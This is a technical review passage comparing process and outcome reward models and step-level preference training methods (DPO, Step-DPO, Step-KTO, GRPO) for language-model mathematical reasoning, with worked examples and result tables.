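Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, the harder MATH problems and far more step labels. Their process reward model, derived from GPT-4 and trained on PRM800K, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems when choosing among 1,860 solutions to each. Their outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. The process model did better than the outcome model for every number of solutions, and its lead grew as the number increased. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome model's accuracy, unlike the process model's, fell slightly as the number of solutions increased, which suggests that it gave some wrong solutions high scores.

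This result cannot show how much of the lead came from the step labels, because the two models trained on different solutions. The outcome model learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as much data as PRM800K. The process model learned from solutions that the researchers had selected because they were wrong but convincing. Training an outcome model on PRM800K alone would have been unfair, since only about one in seven of its solutions reaches the right answer. Mixing those solutions with random ones did not improve the outcome model. Outcome labels also mark some solutions with faulty reasoning as successes because their final answers are right. This may hurt the outcome model, though the problem might not arise in other domains.

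To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with models that had used about 200 times less computing in pretraining. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- A step label for every step up to the first error, from the large process reward model.
- An outcome label from the large process reward model, which counted a solution as correct only if every step passed.
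- An outcome label from checking the final answer.

The large reward model labelled all of these solutions, because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. It labelled a step as wrong whenever it gave the negative label a probability above 20%. The threshold was low because the model tended to rate steps too favourably.

Lightman and colleagues deliberately had the large model stop labelling at the first error, as they had with human annotators, although it could have labelled the later steps without extra human effort. The step labels therefore added only the location of the error to the information in the large model's outcome labels. Labels on later steps would have given step supervision a further advantage and made the comparison harder to interpret.

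When choosing among 500 solutions, the small model trained on step labels did best at every training-set size, even though the test counted only final answers. Outcome labels from the large model worked noticeably better than final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which the large model could reject. They consider the large model's outcome labels the fairer baseline, since such solutions may be unusually common in MATH, but they leave that judgment to the reader.

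The experiment is good evidence that locating the first error helps when the labels are consistent. Human experts often disagree about where the first error is, so step labels could have a smaller advantage with human annotators. The large model had also been trained on step labels itself, and the small models were partly learning to copy it.

### Choosing which solutions to label

The 2.6-fold saving that Lightman and colleagues report comes from choosing which solutions to label, a practice called active learning, instead of labelling solutions at random. Both methods use step labels, so the figure does not measure the advantage of step labels over outcome labels.

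The researchers first trained a small selector model on one solution per problem, then had it score 1,000 more solutions per problem. Of the solutions they picked for labelling, 80% were the highest-rated ones with wrong answers. The other 20% were the highest-rated of the rest, whether right or wrong. The large reward model then labelled the steps. As with PRM800K, the aim was to label wrong solutions that the current model rated highly.

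The researchers compared the slopes of lines fitted to accuracy against the number of labelled solutions, and estimate that active selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. The gain seemed to weaken at the largest size, 200 solutions per problem, perhaps because that was a fifth of the 1,000 candidates and few distinctive ones were left. Retraining the selector between rounds produced no improvement and made training unstable. PRM800K was collected with repeated retraining of this kind, but human labels were too expensive to test whether the retraining had helped.

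### New subjects, and the disagreement with the earlier study

Lightman and colleagues also tested the large models on questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, which appeared after they compiled the pretraining data. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Examination | Questions | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
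| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The process reward model scored highest on every examination, including chemistry and physics, although its step labels covered only mathematics. The outcome model did worse than a majority vote on all three AP examinations and better only on the AMC competitions. Each examination has few questions, and the process model's overall lead of 9.1 points over the outcome model is about 21 questions. These are the same large models, so the confound from their different training sets remains.

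Lightman and colleagues explain the apparent conflict with Uesato and colleagues by the amount of supervision. In their small-scale results, a little step supervision gives about the same accuracy as a lot of outcome supervision, which is the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. With more step labels, the process model becomes more accurate than the outcome model. The explanation is plausible, because PRM800K has nearly fifty times as many annotated solutions as the earlier study. But the problems also differed. Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, where solutions are short, and step labels add less when an outcome model already recognises most correct steps.

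### Smaller gaps in best-of-N selection

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find much smaller differences in best-of-N selection, and in one of them the outcome model does better. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics problems.

| Study | Solutions per problem | Outcome-trained | Step-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zheng and colleagues | 8 | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Chen, He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 128 to 512 | 58.9% | 59.9% |
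| Chen, He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 128 to 512 | 64.7% | 66.3% |
| Chen, He and colleagues, Llama3.1-8B | 128 to 512 | 50.3% | 51.5% |
| *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* | 8 to 128 | 73.9% | 69.1% |

Even within the study by Chen, He and colleagues, which model did better depended on the problems. When choosing among 512 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, the process model scored 58.4% on 500 MATH problems and the outcome model scored 59.4%. On Chinese college-entrance questions, which neither model had trained on, the process model scored 47.3% and the outcome model 41.3%.

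The comparison in the last row is unequal in the opposite direction from PRM800K's. The process model trained on only a fifth of PRM800K, while the outcome model trained on a larger set of solutions, from which a language-model judge had removed doubtful cases. Plentiful outcome labels again matched or beat scarce step labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a published process model trained on far more step data, scored 74.1% on the same test, level with the outcome model.

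The two kinds of model differ far more at finding errors than at selecting the best solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared two 72-billion-parameter models that were almost tied in best-of-8 selection. On ProcessBench, the process model scored 78.3, while the outcome model, applied to one solution prefix at a time, scored 38.9. In an ablation reported in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, removing all step labels from the new method lowered its best-of-N accuracy by only 0.2 points but its ProcessBench score by 9.6.

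Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that best-of-N accuracy is a biased test of process reward models, because it rewards a model for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning and penalises one that rejects it. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K located the error in 38.2%, and the team's own 72-billion-parameter model did so in 58.1%. They also found that several published process models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The lowest score largely determines a solution's total, so these models were mostly scoring the answer.

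How much this matters depends on how often wrong reasoning leads to a right answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mismatches between answer and reasoning are extremely rare on the 500 MATH problems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found a substantial share of mismatches, which grew with problem difficulty. Mismatches may be concentrated in problems harder than MATH, which would help reconcile the two results, but the judges may also have differed in strictness. A correct choice between only two options is weak evidence of sound reasoning, and in the same 2026 paper, models asked to pick the better of two responses often chose correctly but gave a faulty reason.

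### Solutions that repair their own errors

Process reward models do worst on long solutions by models that correct themselves. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, one policy was a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and 51.6% of its attempts were correct. The process model trained on part of PRM800K picked a correct attempt only 46.0% of the time, worse than choosing at random, while the outcome model did so 62.4% of the time. PRM800K has no labels after the first error in a solution, so a model trained on it has had little chance to learn what a recovery looks like.

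The product rule makes this worse, since one low score stays in the product however well the solver recovers. The researchers instead estimate two probabilities for each step: a break probability α, that the step spoils reasoning that was sound, and a repair probability β, that it fixes reasoning that was faulty. If gₜ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)βₜ

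Suppose g is 0.90 after step 3 of the fraction solution. The slip at step 4, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.05, lowers it to 0.19. Step 5, which builds on the slip, has α = 0.1 and β = 0.02 and leaves g at 0.18. If the solver then notices that 7/14 is not 2/5 and redoes the expansion in a sixth step, with α = 0.02 and β = 0.9, g rises to 0.91.

This also lets the trainer combine both kinds of label. A step label trains g at that step, an outcome label trains g at the end, and the error at the end passes back through the formula to every earlier α and β. In best-of-N selection, the combined model averaged 74.4%, only slightly above the outcome model's 73.9%. On ProcessBench, it scored 65.8, compared with 58.3 for a version trained on step labels alone and 56.2 for one trained on outcome labels alone. Fixing β at zero, so that no mistake could be repaired, lowered accuracy on every test.

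### Other subjects and verifiers that write out their checks

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) compares both kinds of reward model, trained under the same conditions, on mathematics and on multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. It also includes generative verifiers, which write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. A verifier's score for a solution is the probability that the verdict is "Yes", averaged over 10 or 16 separately written checks.

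In mathematics, where people supplied the step labels, the process models beat the outcome models, and generative verifiers, which write out their checks, beat verifiers that gave only a number. Across the 14 fields, the ordinary process model did no better than the ordinary outcome model. A generative verifier trained on outcome labels was the most reliable and improved on the others in every field. The generative verifier trained on step labels was not competitive.

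Lee and colleagues give two reasons for the disappointing results of step labels outside mathematics. Those labels came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and were noisy. When the researchers added artificial noise to the mathematics labels, the ordinary process model performed much worse, while the generative outcome verifier held up. The disappointing results may therefore be better evidence about noisy step labels than about accurate ones.

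The other reason is length. If a process model wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, it passes a correct five-step solution 90% of the time but a correct fifty-step solution only 36% of the time. Long solutions also made the training data harder to prepare. The researchers had a language model write checks and kept only those that matched the labels. A check for the step-level verifier had to match every step label up to the first error, which greatly changed the mix of solution lengths. This filter left 94,156 checks for the 14 fields, compared with 171,780 for the outcome verifier, although the two sets were almost the same size in mathematics.

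TIPS, the method from the previous section that rewards a judge only for its final verdict, also produces a generative verifier. In a best-of-8 test by Fan, Cong and colleagues, the verifier chose the right answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.2% for a process model trained on rollout labels and 67.8% for a majority vote.

Most of that advantage came from the underlying model. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 72.8% in the same test with only a prompt asking it to judge the solutions, so training on outcome labels added half a percentage point. The best possible selection from these solutions would have scored 78.1%.

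## Preference training against a whole solution or a single step

Preference training can change the policy directly, without a reward model to score attempts. The trainer collects preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and trains the policy to favour the preferred one. In mathematics, the trainer can make a pair just by checking answers, preferring a solution that reaches the right answer to one that doesn't. A trainer who knows where the rejected solution went wrong can instead pair the wrong step with a correct replacement.

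### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, known as DPO, that most step-level preference training adapts. Like the derivation of the progress advantage, it starts from a policy that earns rewards but pays a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference policy. With a reward r for each whole response y to a prompt x, the best policy has the same form as before:

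π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is again the scaling factor, and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability of preferring y⁺ to y⁻ is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) drops out of the difference, and making the observed preferences as likely as possible means minimising

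L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

A model writes a solution one step at a time, so the log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) show from the gradient of the loss that each update raises the log-probability of every step in the preferred solution and lowers that of every step in the rejected one, all with the same weight, which is β/2 at the start of training.

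### Why a shared opening cancels

Suppose that both solutions in a pair open with the same k steps. The terms for those steps then appear twice in the loss, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancel exactly. What remains is

L = −log σ( β Σ log [π(sₜ⁺|…) / π_ref(sₜ⁺|…)] − β Σ log [π(sₜ⁻|…) / π_ref(sₜ⁻|…)] )

with both sums running only over the steps after k. The trainer gets the same loss by moving the shared steps into the prompt.

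In the failed fraction solution, steps 1 to 3 are correct, step 4 reads 5x = 6x − 7, and step 5 concludes that x = 7. A whole-solution pair might match it with a preferred solution that calls the denominator d, writes the numerator as (d + 7)/3, finds d = 35 and answers 14. The two solutions share no steps, so DPO pushes down all five steps of the failed solution equally, including the three correct ones.

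A step-level pair instead puts the problem and steps 1 to 3 in the prompt, with 5x = 6x − 14 as the preferred step and 5x = 6x − 7 as the rejected one. Both versions of step 4 begin "5x = 6x −", so that part cancels and the training signal falls on the number after the minus sign. The loss does not reward making steps 1 to 3 more or less likely, though training can still shift their probability slightly because all of a model's predictions depend on the same parameters.

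Over many pairs, whole-solution training does less harm than this single pair suggests, because preferred solutions raise the probability of the same correct set-up that rejected solutions lower. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes the same conflict in reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, where one attempt encourages the opening steps and another discourages them. The opposing updates add noise, so training needs more pairs to average it out.

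### How the loss can fall while the right step becomes rarer

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between how much the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected steps have changed from the reference policy, so it can fall even when both steps become less likely. Suppose the reference policy writes the correct step, 6x − 14, with probability 0.85 and the incorrect step, 6x − 7, with probability 0.10, and β is 0.1. If training moves these probabilities to 0.90 and 0.05, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.656. If training instead moves them to 0.60 and 0.02, the loss drops further, to 0.632, although the policy now gets the step right less often. The rest of the probability has moved to continuations outside the pair.

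*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* that this risk is greatest when the two responses are nearly identical, as in a good step-level pair.

A common remedy is to add to the loss the term −log π(y⁺|x), which grows as the preferred response becomes less likely. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (IRPO, 2024) does this for pairs of whole solutions and reports that the term matters for reasoning tasks. Xu, Yu and colleagues apply it only when the policy gives the preferred response a lower probability than the reference does.

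### Finding the step and building the pair

*Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses rollouts to locate the error in a failed solution. It samples four continuations after each step and calls the first step from which none reaches the right answer the "first pit". The rejected response is that step alone. The preferred response is a complete correct continuation from the step before it, so both responses follow the same prefix. If every step has at least one successful continuation, the method discards the solution.

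They then varied the pairs while keeping the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Math model.

| Preferred | Rejected | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole failed solution | 74.83% | 34.92% |
| Correct continuation to the end | First pit only | 78.47% | 37.68% |
| Next correct step only | First pit only | 75.74% | 35.76% |
| Correct continuation to the end | First pit and all later steps | 75.89% | 36.82% |

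Penalising the later steps lowered the GSM8K score by 2.6 points. Hwang and colleagues had expected some harm, because the steps after an error are often sound reasoning from a wrong number, as in step 5 of the fraction solution. Shortening the preferred response to one step lowered the score by about as much. If a trainer contrasts one step with one step, most of the gain over whole-solution pairs therefore disappears, even though the prefix still cancels. A complete continuation also teaches the policy how to finish from the corrected step.

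Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) contrast single steps in *Step-DPO*. GPT-4 finds the first wrong step of a failed solution, and the policy resamples from the steps before the error until it produces a correct replacement. The researchers found that replacements written by the model itself worked better than ones written by people or by GPT-4, whose style is further from the model's own. With about 10,000 pairs and fewer than 500 training steps, they report gains of nearly three points on MATH for models with more than 70 billion parameters. For Qwen2-72B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.8%.

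Step-DPO compares single steps instead of whole solutions, and it also uses extra information from GPT-4, which reads the solution and judges its steps. The first-pit method uses no judge and gets all its information about steps by checking the final answers of sampled continuations.

*Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) creates errors instead of finding them. The method takes a solution with the right answer, chooses a step, and has the model continue from there at a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 per step up to 1.4, because a sudden jump produced garbled text. The method then pairs a continuation that ends in a wrong answer with the rest of the original solution. The error may come after the first new step, so the rejected continuation may still contain some correct lines.

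This method assumes that a solution with a correct answer has only correct steps. Lu and colleagues checked 369 steps from 87 such solutions and found two errors. This error rate is lower than those measured on harder problems, partly because they had already removed solutions in which the model apologised or corrected itself. To teach the general form of a solution, they mix the step-level pairs with ordinary whole-solution pairs.

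Xu, Yu and colleagues make the smallest edits. They found that about 75% of Qwen2-7B's errors were slips within a step, such as a miscalculation or a dropped term. They then had the model insert such slips into its own correct steps, changing around ten tokens each time. Turning 6x − 14 into 6x − 7 is an edit of this kind. Training on these pairs and whole-solution pairs, with the extra likelihood term, raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH. The 72-billion-parameter version improved by one point, half the gain Lai and colleagues obtained from the same starting model.

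### Branching at the most helpful step

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, instead branch from the step with the highest estimated advantage, meaning the one that most improves the chance of success. They estimate advantages by running four rollouts from each step. They then sample two continuations from the chosen step, one successful and one not, and use them as a preference pair.

In the failed fraction solution, the advantages were 0, +0.1, 0, −0.8 and −0.1, so GPO would branch after step 2, where the model sets up the equation, rather than at the mistake in step 4. The two solutions in the pair would then share steps 1 and 2, and the contrast would include everything after them, even a correct step 3 if the failed continuation words it differently.

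With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model already trained to reason at length, this approach beat whole-solution DPO on all seven test sets. It gained 4.4 points on MATH, 2.4 on GSM8K and between 1.1 and 3.7 on three general-knowledge and reasoning sets, and it solved two more problems on each of two 30-problem competition sets. Branching at a random step did worse on both sets where it was tested, so the choice of step matters. Preparing the pairs took 1.8 times as long as for ordinary DPO, and the benefit of extra rollouts levelled off at around 12 per step.

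Fifty students also chose the most critical of four steps in each of five solutions. Between 44% and 88% agreed with the method's choice, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The other three options were random steps, which probably made the task easier than picking a step from the whole solution.

*CPL* (2024) also uses advantages, but puts them into the loss. It argues that pairs built around the first error explore too little of the space of possible solutions, and that some of these pairs should count for more because they differ far more in advantage.

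### Weighting every step

Xu, Mao and colleagues object that a single-step pair throws away the rest of the solution. Their method, Full-Step-DPO, keeps whole solutions but gives each step its own weight in the gradient. If a scoring model gives step i the score rᵢ, the weight is

αᵢ = exp(γrᵢ) / Σ exp(γrⱼ) for the preferred solution

αᵢ = exp(−γrᵢ) / Σ exp(−γrⱼ) for the rejected solution

Setting γ = 0 weights all steps equally, as ordinary DPO does, and a very large γ puts all the weight on one step. The researchers used 0.5. They call their scorer a process reward model, but they trained it by labeling every step with the outcome of the whole solution, so it is an outcome reward model that makes a prediction at every step.

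With γ = 0.5, the weighting is mild. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no step can get more than e⁰·⁵ (about 1.65) times the weight of another. For the failed fraction solution, an ideal scorer of this kind would give the steps 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Their weights would then be 17%, 16%, 16%, 24% and 26%, so the three correct steps would still receive half of the downward push, compared with 60% under equal weights.

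### Labels without pairs

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, drop pairs altogether. They build on Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. KTO takes single responses marked right or wrong. For a step s, let r = log [π(s|…) / π_ref(s|…)], and let z₀ measure how far the policy has drifted from the reference on average. The loss is

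λ[1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a right step

λ[1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for a wrong step

where λ sets the weight of each kind of label. Step-KTO adds this step loss to the same loss for the whole solution. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judges the steps with the reference solution in view, and a program checks the final answer.

On the failed fraction solution, the outcome part pushes all five steps down, while the step part pushes steps 1 to 3 up and step 4 down. If the trainer weights the two parts so that each step counts equally in both, the pushes on steps 1 to 3 cancel at the start of training and step 4 is pushed down twice as hard. Together, the two labels come close to the shared-prefix effect without a second solution to compare against.

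### Measured gains over whole-solution training

The table gives MATH accuracy in experiments that compared step-level pairs with whole-solution DPO on the same starting model. In the results from Lu and colleagues, both methods used the same number of pairs.

| Study | Starting model | Before | Whole-solution DPO | Step-level pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 34.8% | 34.9% | 37.7% |
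| Lu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 43.2% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| Lu and colleagues | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | InternLM2-20B | 55.8% | 57.5% | 58.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.6% | 82.4% | 86.8% |

Step-level pairs gave higher accuracy in every comparison, by 0.3 to 4.4 points, but comparing the methods on equal amounts of data can exaggerate the difference. On MathCoder, raising the number of whole-solution pairs from about 12,000 to about 31,000 lowered accuracy from 42.9% to 41.1%, and the step-level method was only 0.4 points better than training on the smaller set of whole-solution pairs. Lu and colleagues also found their method not very effective for solutions written purely as code.

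Single-step pairs look weaker in the comparison by Xu, Mao and colleagues. For two of the four starting points, they used the Step-DPO models released by Lai and colleagues, and they trained the other two models themselves with the released code and data.

| Starting model | Before | Whole-solution DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
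| Llama-3-8B | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

Step-DPO gained about one point on three models and lost 0.8 points on the fourth. It lowered accuracy in five of eight tests on unfamiliar problems, drawn from a Chinese college entrance examination and university science courses, while Full-Step-DPO raised accuracy in seven.

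The fall from 53.9% to 20.0% is a collapse in training, so we can infer little from it about how whole-solution pairs perform when training is stable. Full-Step-DPO still compares whole solutions and, at γ = 0.5, weights their steps fairly evenly, yet it does not collapse. Its success is therefore weak evidence for focusing narrowly on the wrong step. Part of its gain may come from the choice of pairs, since it keeps the correct solutions that its scorer rates highest and the wrong ones it rates lowest.

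Lin and colleagues compared Step-DPO with IRPO, a stabilised whole-solution method, and repeated the training for up to three rounds, sampling new solutions from the updated model each time. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 53.4% before this training.

| Method | Labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRPO | Outcome | 58.2% | 57.2% | 55.4% |
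| KTO | Outcome | 56.2% | 59.4% | 60.6% |
| Step-DPO | Step | 56.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Step-KTO | Step and outcome | 59.4% | 63.6% | 63.2% |

Step-DPO finished the first round 3.4 points above the starting model and 1.4 points, or seven problems, below IRPO. Lin and colleagues describe these gains as limited, but they report no later rounds for Step-DPO, so the result does not show that it stalls with further training. They also used Llama-3.3-70B to find the errors, whereas the original Step-DPO used GPT-4. The Step-DPO baseline in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes its step labels from a reward model in the style of Math-Shepherd. A weak score for "Step-DPO" may therefore reflect a weak source of step labels.

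Comparing Step-KTO with KTO is the closest test of what step labels add, because the two methods differ only in the step loss. Step-KTO led by 2.6 points in the third round. On two 70-billion-parameter models, it led by 0.6 and 1.0 points after one round, which amounts to three and five problems.

In a test by Lin and colleagues, training with step labels reduced reasoning errors only slightly more than training on outcomes alone. They had another language model, QwQ-32B-Preview, look for errors in solutions that reached the right answer. The share with at least one wrong step fell from 27.3% to 19.9% under Step-KTO and to 21.1% under KTO, which uses only outcomes. The difference of 1.2 points is about four solutions in 300. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that step-aware preference training produces more faithful reasoning than training on final answers,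 but this comparison supports that claim only slightly. The survey also lists IRPO among the step-level methods, although IRPO compares whole solutions by their final answers.

### Matching eight times as much positive data

Setlur and colleagues measured the value of step-level pairs in terms of training data. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with worked solutions, and trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on sets of increasing size. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the given solutions, the error rate fell slowly as the number of synthetic examples D grew, roughly as D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH.

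They next had each fine-tuned model write 100 solutions per problem and trained on up to four varied ones that reached the right answer. This worked as well as doubling the synthetic data. They attribute much of the gain to the model's own solutions being easier to learn from than a stronger model's, because the advantage remained when they kept only one solution per problem.

Standard DPO on pairs of correct and failed solutions from the same model did no better than supervised fine-tuning, and adding more synthetic problems did not help. Adjusting β reduced the damage but did not fully remove it. Pairing solutions that differed as much as possible in wording did somewhat better.

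For the step-level version, the researchers took eight failed solutions per problem and used rollouts to estimate the chance of success after each step. They cut each solution at the first step with the lowest estimate, which in practice is the point from which the policy cannot recover. In the fraction solution, exact values would put the cut at step 5, where failure is certain, but a noisy estimate of 0 after step 4 would move it to step 4. With these pairs, accuracy kept improving as the data grew, and it matched what supervised fine-tuning would reach with eight times as many synthetic examples.

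The eightfold figure measures how much more positive data supervised fine-tuning would need. It excludes labelled failures, annotation hours and the compute used for rollouts. Training on the model's own correct solutions accounted for a factor of two, and the failed solutions accounted for the remaining factor of four. There is no corresponding ratio between step-level and whole-solution pairs, because standard DPO never outperformed supervised fine-tuning.

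Even many times more data also improves accuracy only modestly when the curve is this flat. According to the fitted curves, eight times as much data multiplies the error rate by 0.73 on GSM8K and by 0.90 on MATH, so a model that got half of the MATH problems wrong would still get 45% wrong.

No annotator marked any step in this experiment. Both kinds of pair rely on the same final-answer check, and the step-level pairs also use rollouts to locate the step. The result therefore shows what a trainer can gain by contrasting single steps instead of whole solutions, but not what human step labels would add.

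### What the model unlearns

Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain to what each kind of data teaches. A solution can reach the right answer and still contain a spurious step (one that is wrong or irrelevant). In one of their examples, Betty has half the price of a $100 wallet and receives $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents. The model's solution calculates the total she needs as 100 × 2 = 200, never uses that figure, and correctly answers that she is $5 short.

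Supervised fine-tuning on this solution makes the useless multiplication more likely and teaches the model that the correct next line follows from that multiplication. On another problem, the same habit could lead to a wrong answer. To test this, the researchers inserted spurious steps into solutions that still ended correctly. A model trained on these solutions did worse than one that had never trained on its own solutions, and it wrote more spurious steps. Step-level training with failed solutions then raised its accuracy by more than six points.

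Rollouts can identify a spurious step because the policy fails more often after writing it, which gives the step a low advantage. The researchers prove that, for pairs with a shared prefix, DPO has the same optimal policy as an objective that imitates each step with weight exp(A/β), where A is the step's advantage. The result requires that rejected steps are sampled from the policy and that preferred steps are sampled more often the further their advantage exceeds that of the rejected step. If β is 0.5, step 4 of the fraction solution, with an advantage of −0.8, gets a weight of 0.20, while the neutral steps 1 and 3 get 1. The policy still imitates the mistake in step 4 a little, but much less than the correct alternatives, so probability shifts from the mistake to them.

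The practical algorithm departs from this theorem. As written, it pairs a complete correct solution with a failed solution cut off after the critical step, and both start from the problem. The two usually open with different steps, so the probabilities of those steps do not cancel in the DPO loss. If the cut in the fraction solution falls after step 4, DPO still lowers the probability of the correct steps 1 to 3, and only step 5 is left out. By contrast, the method of Hwang and colleagues, which Setlur and colleagues say they follow, puts the earlier steps in the prompt. The theorem therefore does not directly explain the eightfold result. Cutting the solution at the failing step may itself account for much of the benefit, because DPO then does not penalize reasonable steps that follow the error.

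A fuller version of the algorithm also takes rejected examples from solutions with right answers, cutting each one off at the first step with a low estimated chance of success. In Betty's case, the rejected text would end at the needless multiplication. Adding these examples lowered the error rate on MATH at every data size. Outcome labels could not have supplied them, because they mark every solution with a right answer as a success.

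The method depends on accurate estimates. As with other rollout labels, a spurious step can get a high advantage if the model usually recovers from it, and training will then reinforce that step. The researchers demonstrated a related failure in a small puzzle in which a model traces a path through a star-shaped graph. The hard part is naming the node next to the centre, and supervised fine-tuning led the model to memorise that node for the training graphs. Step-level DPO corrected this when it started from an early checkpoint, but brought no improvement when it started from a model that had already memorised the answers. Rollouts from that model nearly always succeeded on the training graphs, so the critical step no longer stood out.

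### Step-level pairs for agents

The same construction applies to agents. The shared prefix is the run up to some turn, and the pair is two possible next actions. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes CausalFlow, which changes individual steps of a failed run to find the one that caused the failure, then pairs that step with a validated correction.

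Training on such a pair does not require running the agent again, because the loss needs only the text of the two actions and the preceding turns. Checking that the correction works does require a rerun, and the trainer cannot always undo the original action first. If a language model proposes the correction and nobody can replay it, the only evidence for the pair is that model's judgement. People and models often disagree about which step of an agent's run was decisive, so some of the rejected actions will be harmless.

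## Reinforcement learning with a final reward or with step scores

Preference training compares existing solutions, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy writes new attempts throughout training and the trainer rewards each one. When a program can check the answer, the simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trainer assigns this reward to the last token of the attempt and 0 to every earlier token, so it needs a rule for passing credit or blame back to the earlier tokens.

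### Updating a policy from one reward at the end

For each token aₜ that the policy wrote in situation sₜ, the trainer calculates a weight wₜ and moves the policy's parameters in the direction

Σ wₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The term ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction that raises the token's probability fastest. A positive weight makes the token more likely in that situation, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Algorithms differ mainly in how they set the weights.

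Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses one weight for a whole attempt. The policy writes N attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, every token in it gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy makes ten attempts at the fraction problem from the first section and eight are right. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.5 and each wrong one gets −2. In the attempt with the slip in step 4, the correct steps 1 to 3 also get −2. If all ten attempts opened with the same three steps, the eight positive weights on those steps would exactly cancel the two negative ones. Attempts usually differ in wording, so the cancellation is only approximate. When all ten are right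 or all ten are wrong, every weight is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, explain why this works for whole attempts but not for steps. All the attempts start from the same problem, so their mean reward estimates the policy's chance of solving it, and Aᵢ is a scaled advantage of the whole attempt. By the second step, the attempts have usually diverged, and their mean reward no longer estimates the value of any one situation. An exact fix would require sampling a new group from every intermediate point, which for eight agent runs of 50 turns each would mean 2,800 extra continuations.

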